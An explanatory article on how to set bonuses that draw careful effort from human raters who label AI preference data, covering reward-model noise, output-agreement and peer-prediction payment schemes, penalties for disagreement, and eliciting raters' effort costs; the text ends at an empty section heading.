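# Paying raters for agreement: how large a bonus draws out careful preference labels when no answer can be checked

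## Why the effort behind a preference label is hard to pay for

A preference label is a person's report of which of two AI responses to the same prompt is better. Companies that build AI assistants buy these labels in bulk and use them to train a reward model, a second program that gives any response a numerical score. They then train the assistant to produce responses that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

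Raters, the people who supply preference labels, usually work for pay. Most of their comparisons have no ground truth, meaning no correct answer that the requester (the company or laboratory buying the labels) could check them against. The requester therefore can't tell from a label whether the rater read both responses or clicked at random. One proposed solution is output agreement, a payment rule that gives a rater a bonus when their label matches another rater's. Whether it works depends on the size of the bonus and on what raters expect other raters to do.

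### From one choice to a score

Suppose someone asks an assistant how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and the assistant drafts two responses, A and B. A rater reads both and picks A. Some requesters ask for more detail, such as a rating on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers still tend to reduce these ratings to a choice between A and B before training. The chosen response need not be correct, only better than the other in the rater's judgment.

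The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison, links these choices to scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores, and only the gap between them matters. If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1 and the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that choice, so it is 0.31 for a label for A and 1.31 for a label for B. The size of the penalty's gradient with respect to the gap equals the probability that the model gave to the other choice. A label for A widens the gap with a gradient of size 0.27, and a label for B narrows it with one of size 0.73, so if A is the better response, one mistaken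 label outweighs two correct ones.

### Who still writes the labels

Requesters can also get comparisons from an AI model, and many do. Lambert reports that teams new to RLHF often skip human data because collecting it is slow and expensive, and that the balance of human and AI labels behind the latest models is unknown. Human labels are still in use, though. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", but it gave no quantities.

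AI companies are shifting their spending from preference labels to other kinds of human work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report on the people who do this work, says that chatbots trained on ratings became good at sounding clever but stayed unreliable, and that AI companies have since paid billions of dollars for professionals to write detailed criteria for a good answer. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) describes the same shift, from labelling towards tasks, simulated environments and automatic checkers. Demand for human work is still large. Mercor, one of the biggest suppliers, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of AI models, according to 智东西's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), which cites a report in The Information. That sum covers every kind of work Mercor sells, so it doesn't show how much was spent on preference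 labels, which are probably a shrinking share of a growing market.

Judging responses is still part of the job. One Mercor worker whom 凤凰网 followed went from writing criteria to assessing chatbot conversations for tone and how well the chatbot followed instructions. Nobody has an automatic test for whether advertising copy is good, as they do for whether code runs.

### A guess looks like a judgment

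A rater needs nearly seven minutes to read two 800-word responses at 240 words a minute, and more time to weigh them against each other, but can click a label in a second. Effort here means attending carefully to the comparison, which takes the rater time and which the requester cannot observe.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model the problem with a hidden switch. When the rater attends to a comparison, they choose A with the probability p that a person drawn from the whole population would choose it. When they do not attend, they flip a coin. If the rater attends to a share v of the comparisons, the chance of a label for A is

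v × p + (1 − v) × 1/2

In the wine stain example, p is 0.73. A rater who concentrates half the time and guesses otherwise picks A with probability 0.62. No one can detect the guessing from a single label, but a reward model fitted to many such labels would estimate the gap between A and B as 0.47 instead of 1.

Requesters have tried to check raters' effort by monitoring them. The worker in 凤凰网's report had to install monitoring software before she could start, but such software can at best record what a person does at the computer, not whether she is paying attention. An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) suggests that written reasons are also weak evidence that a rater weighed two responses and preferred the one chosen. Fifty people on Prolific, a site that recruits paid study participants, each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. For four of the pairs, the next page presented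 the response they had rejected as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps. The reasons they gave for choices they had never made were as long as their genuine ones and took as long to write.

### What guessed labels do to a reward model

Errors in preference data are common. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) puts the usual share of wrong labels at 20–40%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39% for HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset from Anthropic. Carelessness is unlikely to explain all of these errors, because a random guess is right half the time and raters would have to guess on 78% of the pairs to get 39% wrong. Some of what researchers count as noise must be honest disagreement between people with different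 tastes. Wu's participants, working on pairs from the same dataset, agreed with its labels only 56% of the time.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports the experiment closest to the case of inattentive raters. It replaced a growing share of the labels in a training set with random ones, then measured how often the resulting reward model ranked responses correctly on two standard tests, RewardBench and RM-Bench.

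| Share of labels replaced at random | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.843 | 0.654 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.655 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.629 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.597 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.452 |

Differences of two or three hundredths mean little, since milder kinds of corruption in the same experiment moved the scores about that much in either direction. Still, the damage is surprisingly small until nearly every label is random. Random errors go in both directions and partly cancel, so they shrink the gaps between the responses' scores but leave their ranking mostly intact.

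Accuracy tests miss that shrinkage. Wu trained reward models of two sizes on HH-RLHF after swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. With 10% swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of the better and worse responses halved once 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger, the error rates expected if raters guessed on about a third and two thirds of the pairs. Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt. With half the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random, but the reward model's own scores rose steadily as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the picks were improving.

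It is less clear how much of this reaches the finished assistant. Gao and colleagues trained a small, 770-million-parameter language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Below 30% noise, ten extra points of noise lowered the model's win rate against the untrained version by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase in noise lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise. These are 2024 results on a model far smaller than current ones. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* describes the later stage of training as amplifying the reward model's errors, because the assistant drifts towards whatever the reward model scores too highly.

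Where the errors fall also matters. *CleanRM* (2026) notes that raters seldom disagree about a response that plainly ignores its instructions, but disagree much more about, say, how to comfort someone. Wu found that reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. Gao and colleagues, however, found that the type of noise made no significant difference at a given rate. The two results may be compatible, because Wu reversed every close pair in the group, whereas Gao's simulated raters still chose the better response in a close pair more often than the worse one until the noise reached 50%, at which point the labels were completely random. Raters who guess at random resemble Gao's, while raters who are all misled by the same cue would produce errors more like Wu's.

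This tolerance for error makes the trained model nearly useless for grading a rater. A rater who supplies 1% of a dataset and guesses on every pair gets about half of them wrong, which adds half a percentage point to the error rate. Wu needed a ten-point increase to move accuracy by 0.9. The model's results also arrive late. Lambert describes a typical contract, worth around $500,000, in which labels arrive in weekly batches for six weeks and the buyer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth. Liu and colleagues call the model's performance an "aggregate, delayed, and noisy proxy" for one rater's effort.

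### Output agreement and the ESP game

The requester may already have a second person's label for the same pair, or can buy one. The idea of rewarding people for matching each other comes from the ESP game, which *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* (von Ahn and Dabbish, 2004) described. The game paired strangers at random over the internet and showed both of them the same picture. Each typed words without seeing the other's, and when both had typed the same word, they scored points and moved on to the next picture. They had two and a half minutes to get through 15 pictures. Players weren't told to describe the picture, but describing it was the easiest way to match because the picture was all they had in common. Words that earlier players had agreed on became taboo for that picture, which pushed later players towards more specific ones.

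In four months, 13,630 people playing the ESP game produced almost 1.3 million labels for 293,760 images. Google licensed the game in 2006 and ran its own version until September 2011, according to EduTechWiki's *ESP game* (2013).

Von Ahn and Dabbish saw that a large group of players could agree, on some popular website, to type "a" for every picture. They relied on random pairing to keep such players apart, and planned to watch for a sudden drop in the time that pairs took to agree. Preference labels are more exposed to this problem than picture labels, because two strangers guessing between A and B match half the time, while two typing random words would almost never match.

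*Learning to Incentivize* (Liu and Chen, 2016) turned the game into a rule for paying workers. The requester sends one task to several workers, pays each a fixed base sum for answering, and adds a bonus B for those whose answers match. Under *peer agreement*, a worker must match one other worker, whom the requester picks at random. Under *group agreement*, a worker must match the majority of the others, and an even split counts as a match for either answer. Both are forms of *peer prediction*, a family of payment rules that score each answer by comparing it with other people's answers. Output agreement is the simplest of these rules.

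### Looking, and reporting what one saw

The bonus must get raters to study the responses and report their judgment honestly. Liu and Chen treat effort and honesty as separate choices, since a rater could study both responses and then submit the opposite of their conclusion. They write P_H for the probability that an honest label is correct when the rater makes an effort, and P_L for the probability when the rater doesn't. Calling a label "correct" assumes that one response really is better, which is a strong assumption where tastes differ.

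Suppose two raters each have P_H = 0.8 and P_L = 0.5. The bonus is $1, and reading properly takes time and trouble that each rater values at 10 cents. If both read and report honestly, they match when both are right or both are wrong, with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If either one guesses, they match half the time. The table gives the first rater's expected bonus in cents, minus 10 if that rater reads, assuming the better response is equally likely to come first or second.

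| First rater's choice | Second rater reads and reports honestly | Second rater flips a coin | Second rater always picks the first response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read, report honestly | 58 | 40 | 40 |
| Read, report the opposite | 22 | 40 | 40 |
| Flip a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always pick the first response | 50 | 50 | 100 |

An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no rater can gain by changing only their own. Honest reading by both raters is an equilibrium because either one would drop from 58 cents to 50 by guessing. The full term is Bayesian Nash equilibrium, which covers cases where each rater knows how burdensome effort is for them but has only a general idea of how burdensome it is for everyone else.

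Honest reading is only one of several equilibria. If one rater flips a coin, the other wastes 10 cents by reading, so two coin-flippers have no reason to change either. Two raters who always pick the first response are also in equilibrium, and they earn the most. So are two who read carefully and both report the opposite of what they find, because they match 68% of the time, just as honest readers do. Liu and Chen acknowledge all of these possibilities. Drawing on earlier work, they argue that reversed reporting pays no better than honesty and is riskier, so raters would probably settle on the truth.

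A rater who guesses still has a 50% chance of matching their partner, and so earns an average of 50 cents from the dollar bonus. Reading honestly raises that chance to 68% if the partner also reads, which adds only 18 cents. If the responses were longer and the rater valued the effort of reading them at 20 cents, the rater would do better to guess even when the partner was honest.

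## How large the bonus must be when effort costs differ

A larger bonus would get that rater to read again. Reading raises the chance of matching an honest partner by 18 percentage points, so a bonus of $1.12 makes reading worth just over 20 cents on average. But the requester has to announce one bonus for everyone, without knowing whether a given rater needs 10 cents or 40 to justify the effort. The 18-point gain also depends on the partner reading, and the partner faces the same choice. Liu and Chen worked out how many raters will read at each bonus.

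### Who reads at a given bonus

The model concerns one task with two possible answers. Each rater who receives it either makes an effort or doesn't. Effort raises the chance of a correct label from P_L, which is at least 0.5, to P_H. Effort costs the rater an amount c, which varies at random between zero and c_max across raters and tasks. F(c) is the share of costs at or below c. Raters know F but not what the task costs anyone else. The requester also knows F, which is a generous assumption. The base payment, b, keeps raters in the job but doesn't affect whether they make an effort, because they get it either way.

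A rater's own cost doesn't affect what the partner submits, so it doesn't affect the chance of a match. If reading is worthwhile at a cost of 30 cents, it must also be worthwhile at 20. Each rater therefore has a cost threshold, c*, and reads only when the cost is below it. Liu and Chen look for equilibria in which all raters have the same threshold.

In general, if a rater's label is correct with probability p and the partner's with probability q, the chance of a match is:

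P(match) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If the partner's accuracy q is above one half, the chance of a match rises with the rater's own accuracy p. Submitting the opposite of one's judgment replaces p with 1 − p, which lowers that chance. This holds even for a rater who hasn't read the responses and is right only 60% of the time. With a partner who is right 80% of the time, that rater matches 56% of the time by reporting honestly and 44% by reversing. So if others report honestly, a rater does best to report honestly too, with or without effort.

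A crowd in which everyone reversed their labels would match just as often, as the previous example showed. If the requester knows beforehand that one answer is more common, Liu and Chen suggest occasionally comparing a label with the toss of a coin weighted towards that answer, which favours honest raters slightly. This won't work if the requester knows only the order of the two responses, because shuffling them makes "first" and "second" equally likely to be better. It could work if the requester knew, say, that one of the two models usually writes the better response.

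### The bonus for full effort

Reading raises p from P_L to P_H, which adds (P_H − P_L)(2q − 1) to the chance of a match. The partner reads with probability F(c*), so the partner's label is correct with probability

q = P_L + (P_H − P_L)F(c*)

A rater whose cost is exactly c* gains as much from reading as it costs, so B(P_H − P_L)(2q − 1) = c*. Substituting for q gives the condition for peer agreement:

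c* = B(P_H − P_L) × [2P_L − 1 + 2(P_H − P_L)F(c*)]

For everyone to read, c* must reach c_max, where F equals 1 and the sum in square brackets becomes 2P_H − 1. The smallest bonus that achieves this is

c_max / ((2P_H − 1)(P_H − P_L))

If the requester could check labels against the truth, a bonus of c_max / (P_H − P_L) would be enough. The extra factor, 2P_H − 1, arises because the requester instead compares each rater with a partner who also makes mistakes.

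Liu and Chen prove that when P_L is above 0.5, each bonus leads to exactly one threshold above zero. The proof assumes that F is strictly concave, meaning that low costs are more common than high ones.

If P_H = 0.8, P_L = 0.6, and effort costs are spread evenly from zero to 50 cents, full effort requires a bonus of 0.50 / (0.6 × 0.2), or about $4.17 per match. With an answer key, a bonus of $2.50 per correct label would be enough. An even spread is the boundary case of the concavity assumption, but it still gives a single threshold here.

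| Bonus | Raters who read, paid for matching | Raters who read, paid for being correct |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 10% | 40% |
| $2.00 | 24% | 80% |
| $2.50 | 33% | 100% |
| $3.00 | 46% | 100% |
| $4.00 | 89% | 100% |
| $4.17 | 100% | 100% |

Because costs vary by task as well as by rater, 24% is the share of all labels made with effort, not the share of raters who read everything.

The required bonus is sensitive to how accurate careful raters are. Full effort would require a bonus of $2.08 per match if their accuracy, P_H, were 0.9, and $12.50 if it were 0.7. The bonus must be larger still for closely split comparisons, where even careful raters often disagree.

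### Why effort rises so steeply

Raising the bonus from $2 to $3 increases the share of raters who read by 23 percentage points, and raising it from $3 to $4 adds another 43. The gains grow because each rater who reads makes reading more profitable for the others.

Suppose the bonus is $4 and nobody reads. Every partner is right 60% of the time, so reading adds 0.2 × 0.2, or four percentage points, to the chance of a match. That is worth 16 cents, so the 32% of raters whose effort costs less than that start reading. The average partner is then right 66% of the time, which makes reading worth 26 cents and raises the share of readers to 52%. The next two rounds raise the share to 66% and 74%, and it eventually settles at 89%. With a $2 bonus, the share starts at 16% and settles at 24%, since each round adds much less.

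*Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) found a similar pattern in simulations. It rates a payment rule by the amount of spot-checking that would motivate workers equally well. Peer prediction scored poorly when workers made little effort, because their colleagues' reports were mostly noise, and improved quickly as effort rose. *Algorithmic Contract Design for Crowdsourced Ranking* (2023) also studies workers with different effort costs who are paid to compare things in pairs, but under its payment rule, the number who make an effort depends only on the workers' own costs. A requester who knows how those costs are distributed can therefore predict how many workers will make an effort without knowing what they expect of each other.

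The feedback also means that a small error in the requester's estimate of effort costs can greatly reduce the number of raters who read. If the highest cost in the example were 55 cents instead of 50, the $4.17 bonus would get 77% of raters to read instead of all of them. If the highest cost were a dollar, only 25% would read. Costs could easily vary this much within a single dataset, because some pairs of responses are twice as long as others. A requester who offers the same bonus for every pair will therefore get careful labels on the short pairs and mostly guesses on the long ones.

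With an answer key, doubling the effort costs would only halve the share of raters who read. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) tested a comparable error in a scheme that uses audits to make annotators verify an AI's output. The simulated requester set the bonus and audit rate assuming annotators would respond fully, but they made only a quarter to three quarters of the expected effort. The scheme still kept effort well above zero and gave more precise estimates than methods that ignored annotators' incentives. Such an error does more harm under agreement pay, because each rater who stops reading also gives the others less reason to read.

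Much also depends on the assumption that low costs are the most common. Reading two 800-word responses takes most people a similar amount of time, so their costs may be similar too. In the extreme case, reading costs every rater 30 cents. If nobody else reads, a rater who reads raises their chance of a match by four percentage points, which covers the cost only if the bonus is at least $7.50. If everyone else reads, the gain is twelve points, and a bonus of $2.50 is enough. At any bonus between those two, everyone reading and nobody reading are both equilibria, and the requester can't tell from the formula which to expect.

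### When careful labels are worth the money

The requester has to weigh accuracy against the bill. Liu and Chen assume that the requester sends each task to N raters and goes with the majority. The requester chooses B to maximise

P^c(N, B) − bN − B × E[N_e(B)]

P^c is the probability that the majority is correct, and E[N_e] is the expected number of raters who earn the bonus. A correct majority label is worth 1 in the formula. Multiplying P^c by V, the dollar value of a correct majority label to the requester, expresses that benefit in dollars.

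With three raters who are each right with probability q, the majority is right with probability 3q² − 2q³. For the even spread of costs, this gives:

| Bonus | Majority correct | Expected bonuses per comparison | Bonuses per additional correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 64.8% | $0 | – |
| $2.00 | 71.4% | $3.26 | $49 |
| $3.00 | 77.4% | $5.17 | $41 |
| $4.00 | 87.4% | $7.85 | $35 |
| $4.17 | 89.6% | $8.50 | $34 |

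The last column divides the bonuses by the gain in accuracy over paying no bonus. A requester should pay $4.17, which buys full effort, if a correct label is worth at least about $34 to them, and should pay no bonus otherwise. A bonus between zero and $4.17 is never best, because each point of accuracy costs more at every lower level of effort.

The $8.50 is high given that the three raters together value their effort at only 75 cents on average. Most of the money pays for matches that would have happened anyway, since two raters who don't read still match 52% of the time. The requester can recover some of it by cutting the base payment, because even a rater who guesses can now expect sizable bonuses.

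Another option is to buy more labels instead of paying for more effort. A majority vote of just under 40 raters who don't read would be about as accurate as a majority vote of three who do. If the base payment is below roughly 24 cents, those extra labels cost less than the bonuses. But this only works if the errors of raters who don't read are independent, and these raters probably all rely on the same cue to be right 60% of the time. Liu and Chen keep the number of raters, N, fixed and leave the best number as an open question.

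The all-or-nothing result comes from the even spread of costs. Suppose instead that the density of costs falls linearly from a peak at zero to nothing at 50 cents. Getting every rater to read still takes a bonus of $4.17, but a bonus is now worth paying once a correct label is worth about $23. If a correct label is worth $34, the best bonus is about $2.60, and 78% of raters read. Paying enough to get every rater to read is never worthwhile, because hardly any raters have costs near 50 cents and the requester would have to raise everyone's bonus to persuade those few.

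The best bonus is easy to find when the requester's payoff is concave, meaning that its curve never bends upwards and so has no misleading second peak. Liu and Chen prove that the payoff is concave under several approximations and assumptions. For peer agreement, they drop the term 2P_L − 1 from the threshold condition because it is nearly zero when P_L is close to 0.5. They also replace the exact probability of a correct majority with a Chernoff-type bound, a standard estimate of how often a majority errs. Lastly, they assume that the density of costs and the product c × F(c) are convex, meaning that neither curve bends downwards. For group agreement, a condition on the third derivative of the estimated accuracy replaces the condition on the density.

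The even spread meets both requirements for peer agreement, yet the exact payoff in the example isn't concave. Liu and Chen drop a term equal to 0.2 and keep one that is at most 0.4. Dropping the 0.2 term would also raise the calculated bonus for full effort from $4.17 to $6.25. A requester whose inattentive raters do noticeably better than chance should therefore calculate the payoff at a range of bonuses, which is quick, rather than rely on the concavity result.

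### Matching one rater or the majority

The bonus needed for full effort stays at $4.17 when each of three raters is paid for matching the majority instead of a single partner, even though a majority is right more often than one rater. If the other two raters split, either answer earns the bonus, so careful reading affects a rater's chance of earning it only when they agree. They are both right with probability q² and both wrong with probability (1 − q)², so a correct answer raises the chance of a bonus by the difference, 2q − 1, the same as with a single partner. But because a rater is also paid whenever the other two split, a careful rater earns the bonus 84% of the time instead of 68%, and the cost per comparison rises from $8.50 to $10.50.

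With four raters, each has three others to match, and three votes cannot tie. If everyone reads, the majority of those three is right 89.6% of the time, and the bonus needed for full effort falls to $3.16. Each rater earns $2.33 on average, compared with $2.83 under peer agreement. But four raters cost $9.31 in total, and their majority is no more accurate than that of three if a coin toss settles ties, so three raters under peer agreement are still the cheaper way to reach 89.6%. Group agreement saves money when the requester wants more labels anyway. Five careful raters produce a correct majority 94% of the time, which costs $12.85 under group agreement and $14.17 under peer agreement.

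Liu and Chen prove that group agreement needs a smaller bonus and a smaller total payment for the same effort if the number of raters is at least

−ln(1 − P_H) / (2(P_L − 0.5)²) + 1

In this example, that means 82 raters for a single comparison. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, as the case of four raters shows. Their formula for the full-effort bonus under group agreement is similarly cautious:

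c_max / ((1 − 2α^(N−1))(P_H − P_L)), where α = exp(−2(P_H − P_L)²)

With ten raters, the formula gives a bonus of $94, whereas an exact calculation gives $2.60. With fewer than ten, the formula gives a negative number. It uses the same kind of bound as the concavity result, and such bounds are loose for small groups. A requester who buys only a few labels per comparison should calculate the probabilities directly.

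*On Cost-Effective Incentive Mechanisms in Microtask Crowdsourcing* (2013) also rewards workers for agreeing with the majority, but finds that the reward needed for the best work depends only on the workers' costs and not on their number, so two workers per task are cheapest. Its conclusion about group size differs because workers in its model who do their utmost reach a quality of 1, which makes their agreement as good as an answer key. Larger groups help only because careful raters make mistakes. If P_H were 1 in the example, the factor 2P_H − 1 would also be 1, and matching one careful partner would provide the same incentive as matching a hundred.

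### When guessing is no better than chance

A rater who clicks at random on shuffled responses is right half the time, so P_L is exactly 0.5. Both sides of the threshold condition are then zero when c* is zero. It is therefore an equilibrium for nobody to read, however large the bonus is, as it was for the two coin-flippers. *Information Elicitation from Decentralized Crowd Without Verification* (2023) found the same under output agreement in a model of two team members, where neither could increase their expected share of the reward by making an effort unless the other did too.

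Whether there is also an equilibrium with effort depends on the bonus. With P_H = 0.8 and costs spread evenly up to 50 cents, the bonus for full effort is $2.78. This is less than the $4.17 needed when P_L is 0.6, because reading now improves a label by 30 points instead of 20. Below $2.78, nobody reading is the only equilibrium. Above it, there are two, with everyone reading in one and nobody in the other. If low costs are more common, partial effort is possible as well. With the density that falls in a straight line, some raters can start to read at $1.39, and at $1.85, three quarters of them can. In general, Liu and Chen show that no effort is possible in equilibrium below

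1 / (2f(0)(P_H − P_L)²)

where f(0) is the density of costs at zero.

Raters would be better off if they all read than if they all guessed. With effort costs spread evenly and a bonus of $3, guessers earn $1.50 each on average. Careful raters earn $2.04, which leaves $1.54 even for a rater whose reading cost is the full 50 cents. Liu and Chen use this comparison to justify setting aside the equilibrium without effort and concentrating on the equilibria with effort. But no rater can switch the whole group to reading alone, and raters who never meet cannot agree to switch together.

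A few conscientious raters might be enough to get the others to read. Suppose the bonus is $4 and 5% of raters read no matter what. Reading is then worth 3.6 cents to everyone else, which is enough for 7% of raters to read, and their reading makes it worth a little more. If raters kept adjusting to one another, all of them would eventually read. With a bonus below $2.78, the share who read would stop growing before it reached everyone, at about 16% for a $2 bonus and 34% for $2.50. In practice, raters can't see each other's effort and would have to infer it from how often they earned the bonus, so the process could be slow.

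Huang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Information Revelation in Crowdsourcing Systems Without Verification*, studied workers who must match the majority of the others and whose answers are no better than chance unless they make an effort. They too found that it is an equilibrium for nobody to work, whatever the reward. They assume that when there are several equilibria, workers settle on the one that is best for all of them. Effort costs every worker the same, but some are more accurate than others when they try. The best reward can then be zero, enough to get everyone to work, or a sum in between that gets only the more accurate workers to make an effort.

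The case for the middle bonus can be strong. Suppose reading costs each of four raters 10 cents, and that after reading, three of them are right 90% of the time and the fourth only 60%. A bonus of about 31 cents gets the three accurate raters to read. If a coin toss settles ties, the majority is then right 91.8% of the time, and the expected bonuses total 93 cents. To get the fourth to read as well, the requester must offer all four raters $1.06 each. This raises the expected bonuses to $3.28 but the majority's accuracy to only 93.2%. The middle bonus is best as long as a correct label is worth between about $2 and $175.

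Liu and Chen also allow accuracy to vary and find that only the averages of P_H and P_L matter for peer agreement. But their proof averages over the rater's own accuracy too, as if raters decided whether to read without knowing how accurate they are. Experienced raters probably have some idea, and those who expect to be more accurate will read for a smaller bonus.

Huang and colleagues show that workers also need a larger reward if they think the others are less accurate. Exaggerating the workforce's accuracy can therefore reduce the reward needed for workers who believe every announcement. But workers who know that the requester sometimes lies discount these claims and demand more, so always claiming high accuracy isn't necessarily the best policy.

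### Charging for disagreement

A bonus for matching also rewards guessers, who match half the time. If the requester charges raters as much for a mismatch as they earn for a match, a guesser makes nothing on average. Witkowski, Bachrach and colleagues (2013) designed such payments in *Dwelling on the Negative* for workers who rank two objects, as preference raters do. In their model, effort costs every worker the same, but workers differ in quality, meaning the probability that they identify the correct ranking. The payments are meant to get workers above a chosen quality to take part and make an effort, and to keep the rest away.

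Suppose reading costs a rater 10 cents, participating raters are right 80% of the time on average, and there is no base payment. If the requester wants to exclude raters who are right less than 70% of the time, a rater should gain about 42 cents for a match and lose the same amount for a mismatch. The table shows what different raters can expect.

| Rater | Chance of a match | Expected payment minus cost of effort |
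|---|---|---|
| Reads, right 90% of the time | 74% | +10 cents |
| Reads, right 70% of the time | 62% | 0 |
| Reads, right 60% of the time | 56% | −5 cents |
| Guesses | 50% | 0 |

Witkowski and colleagues show that the right payments can set the bar for taking part at any level. Raters below the bar have no reason to take part, and the requester doesn't need to test anyone to identify them. The expected cost is the same as under the cheapest scheme available to a requester who already knows which raters clear the bar.

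Without penalties, the smallest bonus that makes a rater with 70% accuracy prefer reading to guessing is 83 cents. The average participant then earns 57 cents per comparison, nearly four times the 15 cents earned with penalties. Witkowski and colleagues found that ruling out negative payments raises the expected cost by a factor of two to five, even when the requester can screen workers directly.

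Few people would accept a job in which they could lose money on a comparison. Adding a base payment of 42 cents to cover the loss would recreate the scheme without penalties, in which a match pays 83 cents and a mismatch pays nothing. Guessers would then earn 42 cents on average and have good reason to sign up. Penalties therefore save money only if raters are willing to risk their own money, or at least money they have already earned on other comparisons.

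Chen and Golab (2026), in *A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification*, asked how large rewards should be relative to penalties. In the basic version of their scheme, raters on the majority side share a fixed reward, and those in the minority share a fixed penalty. Raters either report their own judgment, which is wrong with some probability below one half, or ignore it and all give the same answer, the one that is more common in general. The ratio of reward to penalty must let honest raters take part without losing money and earn at least as much as those who give the common answer.

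The second condition always requires a ratio above some minimum. But if raters who follow the common answer collect more of the reward than honest raters do, a higher ratio makes following more attractive, so the first condition sets a maximum instead. When the maximum is below the minimum, no ratio satisfies both conditions, however high the reward.

One of Chen and Golab's cases has eleven raters, five of whom follow the common answer. The other six report honestly but are wrong 45% of the time, and the two answers are equally likely to be correct. The five need only one honest rater on their side to form a majority, so they are in the majority 98% of the time, while an honest rater is in it only 52% of the time. Honest raters therefore get the reward less often and the penalty more often, so changing the ratio between reward and penalty can't help them. With five raters, two followers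 and an error rate of 15%, the scheme works at the ratio that Chen and Golab use as their starting point. With ten raters, four followers, an error rate of 10% and a 30% chance that the less common answer is correct, it fails at that ratio but works at another.

Chen and Golab checked 150 combinations of group size, number of followers, error rate and prior odds. No ratio worked in 34 of the 100 combinations with an odd number of raters, or in 13 of the 50 with an even number. The combinations form a grid that includes some very inaccurate raters, so these shares don't indicate how often the scheme would fail in practice. The limits are also specific to this way of splitting rewards and penalties, and another scheme might succeed where it fails. Chen and Golab assume that honest raters outnumber those who follow the common answer, so a ratio that meets both conditions doesn't rule out an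 equilibrium in which everyone follows the common answer.

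## How a requester can learn the right bonus

A requester who has just hired a pool of raters doesn't know how burdensome they find the work, and so can't calculate any of these bonuses. In the second half of their paper, Liu and Chen consider a requester who knows only the highest possible effort cost, c_max, or an upper bound on it. The requester sends the same pool one comparison after another and learns the distribution of effort costs, F, by asking raters to report their own for each comparison. Raters can lie, so the payments must leave them little to gain by it.

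### Asking raters for their costs

For each comparison, the requester takes four steps:

1. Assign the comparison and ask each rater to state their cost of effort. If a rater declines to answer, record c_max.
2. Draw a threshold at random, with every value from zero to c_max equally likely.
3. For each rater, calculate the bonus that makes reading worthwhile up to that threshold, using the equilibrium condition for peer agreement and only the costs that the other raters have stated. Then add a small sum, which shrinks as more reports come in.
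4. Announce the bonuses. Raters who stated a cost at or below the threshold earn theirs by matching another rater. The rest enter a lottery for theirs, and their answers don't affect their chances.

The lottery imitates a rater who doesn't read. The requester simulates an answer for every rater, correct with probability P_H for raters below the threshold and P_L for those above it. A rater in the lottery wins if their simulated answer matches another simulated answer picked at random.

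In the earlier example, P_H = 0.8, P_L = 0.6 and costs are spread evenly from zero to 50 cents. If the requester draws a threshold of 30 cents, 60% of costs lie below it, and the bonus is $3.41 once the requester has enough reports to estimate that share well. In a large pool, a rater who qualifies and reads gets the bonus 63.2% of the time, compared with 54.4% for a rater in the lottery, a difference worth 30 cents on average. A rater whose cost is 20 cents is therefore 10 cents better off qualifying and reading, while a rater whose cost is 40 cents would be 10 cents worse off.

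### Why a rater might lie

A rater who overstates their cost can't raise their own bonus, because step 3 leaves out their reports. The lie makes effort look more expensive, which raises the other raters' bonuses, but this helps the liar only if it gets more of them to read, so that the liar matches more often. Raters below the threshold should already have enough reason to read, and those above it are in the lottery, where a larger bonus gives them no reason to read. The lie therefore helps only when the requester has badly underestimated the bonus.

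Overstating the cost also loses the rater money on average. If a rater whose cost is 20 cents states 30, the random threshold falls between the two figures one time in five. The rater then ends up in the lottery and misses a gain that averages 5 cents. Overstating by 10 cents therefore loses the rater an average of one cent per comparison, and doubling the overstatement quadruples that loss.

Raters are tempted to understate their costs because of the small sum added in step 3. The sum makes reading pay slightly more than the threshold implies, so a rater whose cost is just above the threshold would like to qualify. It is included because an estimate based on few reports could otherwise produce a bonus too small to get qualifying raters to read. Liu and Chen argue that the random threshold also limits this temptation, because a rater who understates a lot will sometimes qualify when reading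 costs more than it earns.

That argument works only if the rater then reads. Someone who always states a cost of zero qualifies every time, and can read only when that is worth the effort and otherwise guess. A guesser matches as often as the lottery pays out, so this rater never does worse on the current comparison than an honest one. Low reports hurt the rater mainly by reducing other people's later bonuses, and so their accuracy. If everyone stated zero, the requester would offer $2.50 for a threshold of 30 cents, and 33% of raters would read instead of 60%.

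Liu and Chen prove that it is an approximate equilibrium for raters to state their costs close to the truth. A rater could gain by departing from this equilibrium, but the possible gain shrinks towards zero as tasks accumulate. Within it, raters may understate their costs by an amount that shrinks roughly as the square root of log(t)/t, where t is the number of tasks so far, and may overstate them by an amount that shrinks much faster.

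### Learning while buying labels

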